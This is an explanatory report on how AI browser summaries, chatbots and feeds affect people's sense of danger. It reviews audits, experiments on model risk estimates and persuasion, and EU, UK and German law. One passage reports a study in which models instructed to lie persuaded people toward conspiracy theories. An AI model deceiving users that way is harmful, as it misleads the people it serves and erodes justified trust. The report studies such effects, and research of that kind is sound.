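0.117 × N > 0.212 × F

Summaries increase fear overall when fearless articles outnumber fearful ones by more than about 1.8 to 1. The audit's collection had 3,084 fearless articles and 10,693 fearful ones, a ratio of 0.29 to 1, so fear fell overall, from 78% of the articles to an average of 70% of the summaries.

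The counts also show that a tipping point of 1.8 fearless articles to each fearful one is too high. On average, 9,620 summaries per browser expressed fear, about 1,070 fewer than the number of fearful articles. Since the summaries added fear to about 360 fearless articles, they must have removed it completely from about 1,430 fearful ones, or 13.4% of them. The rest of the 21.2% only went from strong fear to moderate. If any level of fear counts, the tipping point is therefore about 1.15.

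The same calculation for each browser gives a tipping point of nearly 3 for Edge and about 0.8 for Chrome and Comet. If half of 1,000 political articles were fearful, then at the audit's rates Chrome would produce about 516 fearful summaries and Edge about 440. Chrome would still reduce the number of strongly fearful texts.

The audit covered only political news, so its 12% rate of added fear can't be applied to a whole news site, where articles on sport and recipes outnumber those on war. Browsers are unlikely to add fear to recipes that often. The audit was also limited to English-language articles from American outlets. The researchers left out Breitbart and ZeroHedge because the browsers consistently declined to summarise them.

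The fear labels are another weak point. In a check of 25 articles and their 75 summaries, GPT-5.2 agreed with a human annotator 74% of the time, the lowest rate for any emotional or political measure. Some of the disagreement arises because fear is hard to judge, as two human annotators agreed with each other 83% of the time. But labelling errors can look like changes in fear. If the model wrongly labelled 3% of the fearful articles as fearless, those 320 or so articles would make up a tenth of the fearless group, and if it then correctly labelled their summaries as fearful, the browsers would appear to have added the fear. Such errors could account for much of the 11.7%. They are less likely to explain the overall fall from 78% to 70%, unless the model judges short texts differently from long ones.

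### Accurate sentences and flawed summaries

Xia and colleagues found that the source article supported 82.8% of the sentences in an average summary. They contrast this with the less favorable findings of earlier chatbot audits, but much of the difference arises because they scored individual sentences, while the earlier audits scored whole answers.

Suppose a summary has ten sentences and that an error in one makes an error in another no more or less likely. The chance that it contains at least one unsupported sentence is

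1 − 0.828¹⁰ = 0.85

By the same method, a contradiction rate of 2.5% per sentence means that about 22% of summaries (1 − 0.975¹⁰) would contain something the article contradicts. About 85% would contain something the article doesn't support.

Ten sentences is a realistic length, since the 90 summaries that the researchers checked by hand had 880 sentences in total. The 85% estimate is somewhat too high, though. Every sentence was supported in 25.3% of Edge's summaries, 42.1% of Comet's and 12.1% of Chrome's, so about 73% of all summaries had at least one flaw. Errors probably cluster in difficult articles, and summaries differ in length. The 22% estimate fits the sample better, since the sample's 19 contradicted sentences could have affected at most 21% of the summaries.

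Comet had more flawless summaries than Edge, although its sentences were less accurate. If errors were independent, summaries of about five sentences for Comet and eleven for Edge could explain this. Whatever the reason, which browser ranks as most accurate depends on whether accuracy is measured by sentence or by summary.

The 22% estimate is close to the 20% of chatbot answers in which the EBU's journalists found significant accuracy problems, but the two figures measure different things. The EBU counted only errors that could mislead a reader, while many of the browsers' contradictions were minor, such as crediting a book to both of an article's writers when only one had written it. Roughly a quarter of the unverifiable sentences were harmless because they added correct background or drew on other text on the page, such as a video's title. GPT-5.5 marked one sentence as a contradiction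 because the summary had corrected a mistake in the article.

Nine sentences in the sample, each in a different summary, contained claims with no basis in the article. They made up 1% of the sentences but appeared in 10% of the summaries. Browser summaries are probably more reliable than the chatbot answers of 2025, but by much less than comparing 82.8% with the EBU's figures would suggest.

### When a model judges a headline

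A model can also affect the news by judging which stories are serious, even if it writes none of them. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) asked four Chinese models to rate the severity of events on a five-point scale. They wrote several headlines for each of 60 events, half of them real. Compared with a neutral headline, emotional wording with an approximate number raised the ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and a positive version lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52.

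When the models also received the text of the article, the bias in their severity ratings fell by 54% to 80%. A browser summariser reads the whole page, so it resembles this condition. A service that uses a model to sort thousands of headlines might not give it the articles. The service could then rate "Town in fear" as more serious than "Man held after station stabbing" because of its tone, and show it to more people, even though both headlines describe the same attack.

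Such a bias might favour health scares in particular. Zhou and Zhang also classified 63,926 headlines from three Chinese news organisations and found that 25.2% of health headlines relied on suspense, threat or several manipulative devices at once, compared with 7.3% of finance headlines.

The experiment did not use a real feed or news app, so the effect on what people see is still a guess. The emotional headlines changed both the number and the wording, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The results are averages without margins of error, although all four models moved in the same direction.

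### Calmer words and missing doubts

A summary can be calmer than the original article and still overstate what it said. Shortening a text can remove both frightening adjectives and expressions of doubt, since neither is essential to the main point. In the browser audit, the summaries were less fearful overall, but 37 of the 144 unverifiable sentences in the hand-checked sample overstated or overinterpreted the article. For example, one article said Donald Trump had made "few attempts" to win over a rival, and the summary said he had made none.

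Ghafouri and Ferrara also found that longer chains muted emotion and removed hedges, although they measured the two effects in different texts. Nobody seems to have counted both frightening words and hedges in the same large set of news summaries, so it isn't clear how often both changes occur in one summary.

The article about smoked fish might open with a terrified patient, then explain that the study is small, that the people who ate the most fish also smoked more, and that the researchers are unsure whether the fish is to blame. A summary might read "Eating smoked fish every day raises the risk of cancer by 20%, a study has found." GPT-5.2 would probably label this summary as calmer than the article because it expresses no fear, even though it leaves out every reason to doubt the result.

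Leaving out doubt can also make a danger look smaller. After a chemical spill, a local paper might report that officials believe the tap water is probably safe but are waiting for test results. If a summary shortens this to "Officials say the tap water is safe," it sounds calmer, and a family might drink the water because of it. In separate experiments, including one with AI search summaries, researchers have tested how readers react.

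## What AI tools say about a danger, and what readers then believe

A worried person can ask a chatbot how dangerous something is instead of reading an article or its summary. The reply may be a number, such as "about 10%", or a word, such as "unlikely". A wrong answer can mislead people about a danger that newspapers never exaggerated. Researchers have tested what models answer and how AI answers affect readers, but they have almost never tested both for the same danger.

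### Do models overrate vivid dangers?

Language models learn partly from newspapers, so they could pick up the imbalance in news coverage. Researchers could test this by asking a model how many people die from each of the 41 causes that Lichtenstein and colleagues studied in 1978, then comparing its answers with official figures. No published study seems to have done this with current models.

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) came closest, with a task based on the 1978 study in a large set of rationality tests. GPT-4o, GPT-4, DeepSeek v2.5 and two of the larger Qwen models were less prone than people to most of the decision-making biases, and the researchers did not list availability among the exceptions. But they warn that the models' training data may have included such questionnaires. A model could correctly report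 that strokes kill more people than accidents because that fact was in its training data, and still misjudge a danger that has never appeared in a questionnaire, such as the station.

The models did worse on a survey that asks how risky various activities are. They rated moral risks and risks to health and safety far higher than people did, and rated even extreme sports as extremely risky. When the survey asked how likely they were to take the risks, they often gave less cautious answers than people did. A chatbot might therefore state correctly how many people die from an activity and still describe it as more dangerous than most people would. The models' higher ratings aren't necessarily wrong, because people's ratings can be too low.

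*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a more direct test for the availability heuristic. The researchers ask a model how probable an outcome is, ask again after giving it a recent example, and treat the difference as bias. For the station, they might ask about the chance of an attack next year, with and without a sentence about Friday's stabbing. But some change is reasonable. Learning of a third attack in ten years should raise your estimate from 0.2 to 0.3 attacks a year, so only a larger rise would suggest bias.

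*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used tests from the same collection to measure other biases in judgement, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects an estimate. The misleading details moved the average estimates of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B by 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points. In separate comparisons, the models' choice between two options depended on which came first in 30% to 66% of cases. Someone who asks whether the station or the road junction is more dangerous might therefore get a different answer by swapping them.

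Warning the models about biases in judgement slightly lowered their accuracy. Warnings hadn't helped the students in the 1978 study either. Huang and colleagues had more success by altering a model's internal activity as it answered, which cut biased responses by 26% to 32%. All three models are now old, and none of these tests was about how often real dangers occur.

### Turning a probability into words

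A model can describe a risk badly even when it has the right number. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models lists of 100 estimated probabilities for an event, such as a catastrophic flood next year. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of another seven for how certain the prediction was.

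GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrase for the same list, and its choices differed from expert usage by an average of 8 percentage points. Most of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points. A 30-point error means, for example, describing a 40% chance with a phrase that experts use for 70%. All nine models tended to overstate how likely events were, though GPT-5.4 did so by only about one point. Most of the models with large errors were small, so people who use a leading chatbot will probably see errors closer to GPT-5.4's.

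Every model had trouble describing uncertainty, nearly always choosing a moderate phrase such as "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", whether the estimates were close together or far apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for describing likelihood but 0.37 for describing uncertainty. The second score rose to 0.57 when the researchers used a different measure of spread, so part of the low score came from how they measured spread. A chatbot might use the same phrase for a cancer risk based on one small study as for one based on twenty large studies.

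The same weakness appeared when researchers asked models to estimate the risk of ransomware attacks on small businesses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that the models' estimates of individual probabilities were within 6% of human experts' on average, but that the models handled uncertainty less consistently. They sometimes estimated that an AI able to do a harder hacking task would help attackers less than one that could do only an easier task. Small errors can also compound when a calculation multiplies several estimates. If five are each 6% too low, their product is 27% too low (1 − 0.94⁵).

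Some answers mislead because the question has two meanings. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues recall that in 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified processed meat as a cause of cancer. The announcement caused widespread alarm, largely because it didn't make clear that the classification was about whether the meat can cause cancer, not how often it does. "Is smoked fish dangerous?" has the same ambiguity. "Yes, it can cause cancer" and "it causes about two extra cases per 1,000 people who eat it every day" could both be correct, but only the second helps someone decide whether to keep eating it.

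The way people ask about a danger may affect whether they get a number. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite research by Jackson and others, who found that models were less likely to explain a probability when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. If that is still true, a resident who writes "I'm terrified of being stabbed" is less likely to get the crime rate than one who asks calmly.

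### The 10% answer

Some dangers have no official figure. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question's wording came from a survey of AI researchers, so Kauk could compare the models' answers directly with theirs.

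| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

Each model's figure is an average of five runs, while each researcher answered only once, so the models look somewhat more uniform than they are. Kauk's reliability figures imply that single answers from the models would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, which is still only about a quarter of the standard deviation among researchers.

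Models also gave similar answers about the cause. Given four options, they chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers, a race between companies or countries in 10%, and almost never accidents within organisations or deliberate misuse. In agenda-setting terms, their answers were consistent on which attribute of the danger to emphasise as well as on its size. A user who asks about AI risk might therefore read a lot about AI escaping human control and very little about people using it to make weapons.

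Estimates from newer models were no higher than those from older ones, but they varied less. The standard deviation was 5.5 points for models released before March 5, 2026 and 3.4 points for later ones. Price made more difference than release date. After adjustment for other factors, the typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, so people who pay for a chatbot may see a higher number than people who don't. Longer reasoning barely changed a model's estimate, though it raised the upper end of its plausible range by 2.7 points.

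### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

If 241 people worked out the same answer separately, you would have good reason to take it seriously, because their individual mistakes would tend to cancel out. The models did not work separately. They learned from much of the same text, which probably included the survey Kauk took the question from, and 18% of their explanations referred to polls, experts or forecasters. Shared mistakes don't cancel out. If n judgements are equally reliable and the correlation between their errors is r, their average is only as good as that of a smaller number of independent judgements:

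effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, which is an invented figure, the effective number is 241 ÷ 121, or about two.

A shared answer could still bring people's estimates closer together. Suppose every researcher in the survey asked a chatbot and moved their estimate halfway towards its answer of 10%. An estimate of 0% would become 5%, and one of 70% would become 40%. The standard deviation would fall from 23 points to 11.5, although nobody had learned anything new about AI. If journalists then reported that experts were converging, and companies trained new models on those reports, the models' answer would look better supported. Nobody has shown that this is happening, but Kauk warns that AI systems may already convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

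Convergence can sometimes be useful. Some of the people who say 0% or 70% may be badly overconfident, and an answer near the middle of expert opinion could correct them. The models' estimates may also partly reflect knowledge of what AI systems can do. Kauk notes that the higher estimates from expensive models would fit this explanation, but also many others. A good test would be to train a model without published estimates and see whether it still answers 10%.

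There is no death toll to show whether the models exaggerate or minimise this danger. Comparing their estimates with the researchers' gives no clear answer either, because 10% is twice the researchers' median but well below their mean. A chatbot could avoid giving a false impression of agreement by reporting the researchers' range along with its own number.

Kauk used one English prompt and no web search, so chatbots may answer differently in everyday use. But models also resemble each other on related questions. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) reports that 29 models were slightly less willing to take risks than 547 people and varied less. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found that models fell within a narrow part of the human range. Both papers measured willingness to take risks, not beliefs about how large the risks are.

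### One-sided search summaries

The best evidence on how AI answers affect readers is in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025). In April 2025, the researchers showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each topic's page had the same 12 results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Some people also saw a 100-word AI summary of the results, which mentioned only the benefits or only the harms.

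The summaries added no information to the page, and people spent about as long on pages with a summary as on pages without one. Any effect should therefore come from what the summaries selected and emphasised.

The table shows how far each summary moved people towards its own position, compared with people who saw no summary. The scales run from 1 to 6. Each p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the summary had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

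| Outcome | Benefits-only summary | Harms-only summary | Difference in strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 (p < 0.001) | 0.40 (p < 0.001) | p = 0.89 |
| Intention to use it | 0.15 (p = 0.15) | 0.35 (p = 0.001) | p = 0.27 |
| Support for a related policy | 0.06 (p = 0.49) | 0.34 (p < 0.001) | p = 0.10 |

Each summary moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the typical reader of the benefits summary liked the product more than 60% of the people who saw no summary did. The two groups of summary readers saw the same search results, but their attitudes ended up 0.77 points apart.

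Only the harms summary had a significant effect on intentions and policy support, but the last column shows no significant difference between the effects of the two summaries. The results therefore don't establish that warnings persuade people more than reassurance does. For intentions, the plausible values run from −0.05 to 0.34 for the benefits summary and from 0.15 to 0.54 for the harms summary. Only the harms range excludes zero, so only that effect is significant. But the ranges overlap, so the two effects could be equally strong.

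Comparing the two summaries with each other is also harder than comparing either with no summary, because they share a control group. If that group happened to include unusually many people who like raw milk, the benefits summary would look weaker than it was and the harms summary stronger, so two equally strong effects would appear to differ. Allowing for this, the harms summary's advantage on intentions could be anything from −0.16 to 0.56 points. The study doesn't show that warnings are more persuasive, but it doesn't rule out a large advantage.

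Placement had a smaller effect. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than summaries in the middle, but placement did not significantly affect intentions or policy support. Moving the harms summary to the top increased its effect on attitudes by 0.26 points. The increase for the benefits summary was 0.15 points, which could be due to chance. Google usually puts AI Overviews at the top, and these results suggest that moving them down would weaken their influence without removing it.

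Readers also found the harms summaries more useful, though they didn't trust them more. A company that judged its summaries by users' ratings could therefore end up showing more warnings. The benefits summaries had more influence on people who knew little about the topic, and trust in AI generally made people easier to persuade.

The experiment tested a summary that deliberately left out half of the evidence. An AI Overview that mentioned both sides would probably have a smaller effect, and might pull people back from an extreme view. Participants couldn't click on the results and hadn't chosen the question. One of the three attitude scales ran from "harmful" to "beneficial", which comes close to measuring perceived danger, but the researchers averaged it with the other two and didn't ask participants how likely they were to be harmed.

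### Chatbots compared with web search

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with the search engines people would otherwise use. Most of the researchers were at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They asked 1,147 people in Britain to judge true and false claims about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person then researched two of the four topics using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and judged the claims again.

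Chatbot users and search engine users both came to believe the true claims more and the false ones less. Researching a topic improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.26 units in the researchers' statistical model, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed that improvement by only 0.02. The plausible values for that difference run from −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. Chatbot users were slightly faster, taking 18 minutes to research both topics compared with 20 for search users.

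This result may be consistent with journalists' finding of significant accuracy problems in a fifth of AI news answers, because search results contain mistakes too, and an answer with an error can still help with the claim a person is checking. The experiment also mostly tested chatbots on established political questions rather than developing stories. Luettgau and colleagues note that many search engines now show AI summaries, which may have made the two groups more alike.

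The result is reassuring about people's knowledge but provides little evidence about their fear. As in the Focus Online experiment, a chatbot might teach someone the correct trend in knife crime without making them less afraid to walk to the station.

In a second trial, with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to argue for a position or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction changed the results. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects when they allowed models to lie. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Belief in the theory shifted substantially in whichever direction the model argued. People also trusted AI more after the misleading conversations.

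The two studies probably differ partly because of whether the models were allowed to lie. When Costello and colleagues told the models to give only accurate information, the models became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. Later corrections reversed the effect on people's beliefs. A false rumour about a second attacker at the station would therefore be most dangerous if it came from a chatbot set up to spread it.

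A chatbot's conversational style may also lead people to believe wrong answers. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) describes research by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even if its information was "ridiculously wrong". In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), Americans used ChatGPT to check claims about climate change. How credible they found the claims and answers depended mostly on their own characteristics, including whether they already accepted the scientific consensus. The people who most underestimate a danger may therefore be the hardest for a chatbot to convince.

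### Worry, closeness and behaviour

No published experiment seems to have tested whether ordinary AI news summaries change how likely people think a danger is, how much they worry or whether they avoid the news. In the closest experiment, Bagozzi, Mauriello and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite real news articles in a neutral or an extreme tone. The extreme versions had worse effects on readers. But with about 180 people split between the two tones, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. That is larger than the effects of Xu and colleagues' summaries, and a study of this size could easily miss the effect of a realistic change in tone.

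AI can also make a remote danger feel personal. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that asks people about their lives and then helps them write a story in which they experience a particular event. One model describes how the event begins, a second predicts its consequences for that person, and a third turns both into a plot. A fourth suggests the next few words as the person writes. In one experiment, 894 Americans either used the system to write about a cyberattack on satellites, read a story about one by experts, or used the system to write about something unrelated.

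Writing about the attack made it feel 0.38 standard deviations closer than reading the experts' story did, and raised support for satellite security by 0.54. In a similar experiment with 1,007 people on cuts to science funding, the cuts felt closer by almost the same amount (0.36), but policy support rose by only 0.16. So a danger can feel closer without people wanting the government to do much more about it. People who knew little about the subject generally changed more.

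Given the availability heuristic, such a story could also raise a person's estimate of the risk, because it makes the event easier to imagine. Writing a story about missing your train because of a satellite attack doesn't make an attack more likely. Feeling closer to a danger may still help someone who had wrongly dismissed it, and the effect was generally strongest among people who would otherwise have felt the issue had little to do with them. Ordinary chatbots don't offer these stories unprompted, but anyone can ask for one.

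An AI answer may change what people do without changing what they believe about a problem. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and randomly assigned some of them to discuss inflation with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. Most asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally advised them to spend less. The advice altered how people's expectations about inflation affected their spending, but their uncertainty and their explanations of inflation stayed much the same. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot whether the station is safe might start taking taxis because it suggested doing so, without thinking an attack any more likely, and a survey limited to beliefs would not detect the change.

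### A few minutes or several years

Most of these experiments measured people's reactions immediately. The median participant in Xu and colleagues' study finished the whole thing in under five minutes, and a single session can't show what happens to someone who asks a chatbot about danger every week for ten years. The answer depends less on the size of the first effect than on how much of it remains when the next one arrives. If each exposure adds the same effect d, and a share k of the total survives until the next exposure, the total eventually settles at

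long-run effect = d ÷ (1 − k)

If each weekly exposure shifts people's sense of danger by 0.25 standard deviations and half of the effect survives each week, the long-run effect is 0.5 standard deviations. If almost none survives, the long-run effect stays close to 0.25. If 90% survives, the formula gives 2.5, which is implausibly large, so repeated exposures must eventually have less effect. No study of AI summaries has measured how much of the effect on people's sense of danger survives from week to week, so the one-session results are compatible with a large long-run effect or hardly any.

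Cultivation researchers studied this problem in television for decades and found only a weak correlation. There seems to be no comparable evidence for AI tools. ChatGPT was only four years old in November 2026, and Luettgau and colleagues describe field data on how chatbot use affects later attitudes and behaviour as "extremely sparse". The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a plain-language account of the same study, suggests that future research track long-term effects.

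Existential risk from AI would be a good subject for such research, because cultivation theory requires a consistent message and Kauk found one across 33 developers. The theory predicts that heavy chatbot users whose estimates start at 0% and 70% will both drift towards 10% over the years, while light users stay further apart. Researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly, since those who already agree with chatbots may choose to use them more. They would also need to separate the chatbots' effect from the tendency of people who give extreme answers to give less extreme ones when asked again. If one company's next model gave 20% instead of 10%, researchers could check whether that company's users raised their estimates while other companies' users kept theirs the same.

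## What law and published standards require of AI news intermediaries

No law in the EU, the UK or the US requires a feed or an AI answer to give each danger attention in proportion to its size. Most of the rules for these services concern illegal content, false statements about a person or company, or publishers' income. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to addressing risk perception, because it also requires the largest companies to look for harm from lawful, true content.

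### How the Digital Services Act works

The DSA's strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Platforms are services such as X and Facebook that store people's posts and show them to the public.

Article 27 requires platforms to state in their terms and conditions the main criteria they use to rank content, why some matter more than others, and how users can change them. It doesn't apply to search engines. The ranking weights X published in August 2026 are more detailed than the article requires, but even a complete formula doesn't show how much of a feed is about crime, because that depends on how people react to crime posts.

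Article 38 requires the largest services to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. This could help someone whose feed filled up with crime posts after a burglary. A chronological feed meets the requirement, but so would a list of the country's most replied-to posts, which might show everybody the same stabbing. Users also have to find and choose the option. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, people who left the ranked feed kept much the same political priorities, so switching late may not undo the effects of years of ranking.

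Article 34 is the part that could reach risk perception. At least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact, the company must assess the "systemic risks" that arise from its service. These include:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including media pluralism
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm to public health, to children, and to people's physical and mental well-being

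Only the first of these depends on the content being illegal, and none depends on it being false. If a feed showed parents so many accurate reports of a vaccine's rare side effects that many stopped vaccinating their children, the company would have to treat that as a risk to public health.

Under Article 35, the company must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found, such as testing and changing its algorithms. Outside auditors check its work every year. The European Commission, which supervises the largest services, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

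The DSA does not define salience distortion or set a method for measuring it. A company could assess its effects on civic discourse without counting how much of its feed was about murder. It could also correctly note that researchers have not shown that ranking makes people more afraid of crime. The DSA lets the Commission ask companies about risk perception but does not require companies to raise it themselves.

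### Whether AI Overviews and ChatGPT are covered

The European Commission announced in a press release of 31 August 2026, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA). As of early December 2026, the DSA covers ChatGPT's search, but OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, so its first risk assessment is not yet due.

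Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put the number of ChatGPT search users at 159.1 million, about three and a half times the threshold for designation. The designation covers ChatGPT's retrieval of information but not its conversational function (Stan, 2026, *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*).

If a resident asks whether the station is safe and the chatbot searches the web, the DSA covers the answer. It may not cover answers that a model gives from its training data, as the 241 models in Kauk's study did when asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Users may not notice whether the chatbot has searched. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the Commission to settle many such questions about coverage only as its supervision proceeds.

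The European Commission designated Google Search as a very large search engine under the DSA in its first round of designations in April 2023, as Agence Europe's *DSA, European Commission adopts its first set of designations* reported. The Commission has not designated AI Overviews separately, and didn't need to, because the risk assessment covers the whole search service and its algorithms. The preamble to the EU's AI Act confirms that the DSA's risk rules apply to AI models built into a very large search engine. In March 2024, the Commission used its DSA powers to ask Google and Microsoft how their search engines were handling the risks of generative AI, including false answers.

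A browser summariser neither stores posts for the public nor searches the web, so the DSA's duties for platforms and search engines probably don't apply to it.

### Complaints in Brussels

In September 2025, an alliance of German media and digital organisations complained about Google's AI Overviews to the Federal Network Agency, which oversees the DSA in Germany. *German media groups file complaint against Google AI Overviews* (Brooker, 2025) reports that the alliance accused Google of violating key provisions of the DSA. According to heise online's *AI summaries*, the alliance wanted the Commission to open proceedings and warned of serious consequences for media diversity and democratic discourse. heise online's *Fewer clicks on the web?* reports that the Commission had earlier examined AI Overviews informally under the DSA and several other laws. No formal DSA proceedings about AI Overviews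 seem to have followed.

The Commission has gone further on competition, opening a formal investigation in December 2025 into Google's use of publishers' content for AI. Publishers and campaigners had complained that Google was abusing its market power by using this content in summaries that reduced publishers' readership and income, according to heise online's *Google's AI summaries*. A win for the publishers could pay for more local reporting, but it wouldn't change how prominent murder is in AI answers.

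The DSA case closest to this subject is against X. In January 2026, the Commission extended its proceedings to examine whether the company had properly assessed and reduced the risks of the recommender systems behind its feed, including its switch to one based on the AI model Grok.

The DSA also lets independent researchers request a company's internal data to study systemic risks. In the first week this was possible, AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, requested data on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stop at the AI Overview. The answer would show how often people read only a summary about a danger. Researchers could also request data on what share of AI Overviews concern homicide or heart disease, the audit that nobody seems to have published.

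### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates how companies build and label AI systems. Under Article 50, people must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. In a collection of comments published by the Staatskanzlei Rheinland-Pfalz, the German private broadcasters' association Vaunet argued that transparency rules for chatbots are directly relevant to media diversity. However, a reader could learn from a label that AI wrote the summary of the smoked-fish study, but not that the summary left out the absolute risk.

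Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. The ban could apply to a chatbot that a company set up to frighten people into buying alarms, but it would be hard to apply to one that repeated six accurate reports of a stabbing because its search had found them.

The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks. The accompanying voluntary code of practice lists "harmful manipulation" as one of these risks and describes it as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour. The word "strategic" probably excludes an imbalance that a model learned from newspapers, and nothing in the Act requires accurate output to be balanced.

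### The Munich ruling

In January 2026, a Munich publishing house discovered that a Google AI Overview described it as known for dubious practices. The overview, which began with "yes", appeared when people searched for the publisher's brand name together with the German word for a scam, a search that Google's autocomplete suggested. Overviews for this search also said that the publisher lured customers into subscription traps and changed its name to avoid detection. Their source was a law firm's warning that was about a different company and didn't mention the publisher.

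The publisher complained to Google on 2 February, and eight days later a similar overview appeared. On 28 May, the Munich Regional Court granted an interim injunction covering most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The judgment, LG München I (2026), treats AI Overviews as Google's own statements, so Google can't rely on the DSA's protection for companies that only store other people's content.

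German courts had previously held search engines liable for other people's pages only after someone reported an obvious violation. The Munich judges gave several reasons for treating AI Overviews differently:

- The overview made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages.
- Google could check an overview against its sources without contacting the people who wrote them.
- People can find their way around the internet without AI Overviews, whereas they need ordinary search.
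- If Google were not liable, the publisher would have nobody to sue, because no website had made the false claims.

Google argued that users know they should check the links. The court answered that a chance to disprove a statement doesn't excuse it, and compared AI Overviews to front-page headlines, which many people read without opening the paper. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Chatbot users interviewed by Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues rarely felt the need to open sources, which supports the court's assumption.

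*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the court's theory of liability as far from ordinary. The theory is not yet settled law, and Google told reporters that it would appeal, according to ASIS International. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (Grünecker, 2026) notes that days after the ruling, another German court reached the opposite result in a trade mark case about AI Overviews (LG Berlin II, 2026). The two cases concern different rights, so they don't directly contradict each other.

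Even if the Munich ruling stands, it will do little to stop dangers from being exaggerated. The court noted that people and companies must usually tolerate true statements, however damaging. In addition, only those harmed by a statement can sue over it. A station café might be able to sue over a false report that a customer was stabbed inside, but a resident who stays at home because of six accurate reports could not.

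### Media law and the plurality of sources

In July 2026, the licensing commission of Germany's media regulators ruled that Google and Perplexity are content providers when they generate news summaries and answers, according to Reuters' *German media regulator says Google's AI Overviews subject to German media law*. The commission also argued that services that select and present sources can count as media intermediaries, which have their own rules to protect media plurality.

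The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law* reports that German regulators accused Google of breaking transparency rules and of discrimination, because it places its own summaries above links to journalism. Their only objections to Perplexity were missing disclosures and the lack of a representative in Germany. The rulings took effect immediately, but Google said it would appeal.

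Plurality here means a variety of outlets, not coverage of dangers in proportion to their risk. An AI Overview could cite ten newspapers from across the political spectrum that all report the same stabbing. Since the New York Times and Fox News give similar prominence to homicide, a rule giving them equal space would barely change the share of murder stories.

### Google's new duties in the UK

The UK has approached AI search through competition law. In October 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Google had "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to impose rules on how it behaves. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) lists five duties, imposed on 3 June. Google must:

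- let publishers withhold their content from its generative AI
- explain how its generative AI uses publishers' content
- give publishers figures on how users engage with that content in AI features
- take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately, with a clear way to reach it
- explain its approach to attribution

Most of these duties came into force on 3 December 2026, according to techhelp.ca's *The UK just set legal limits on how Google runs search*. The ability to withhold individual pages must be available by 3 March 2027.

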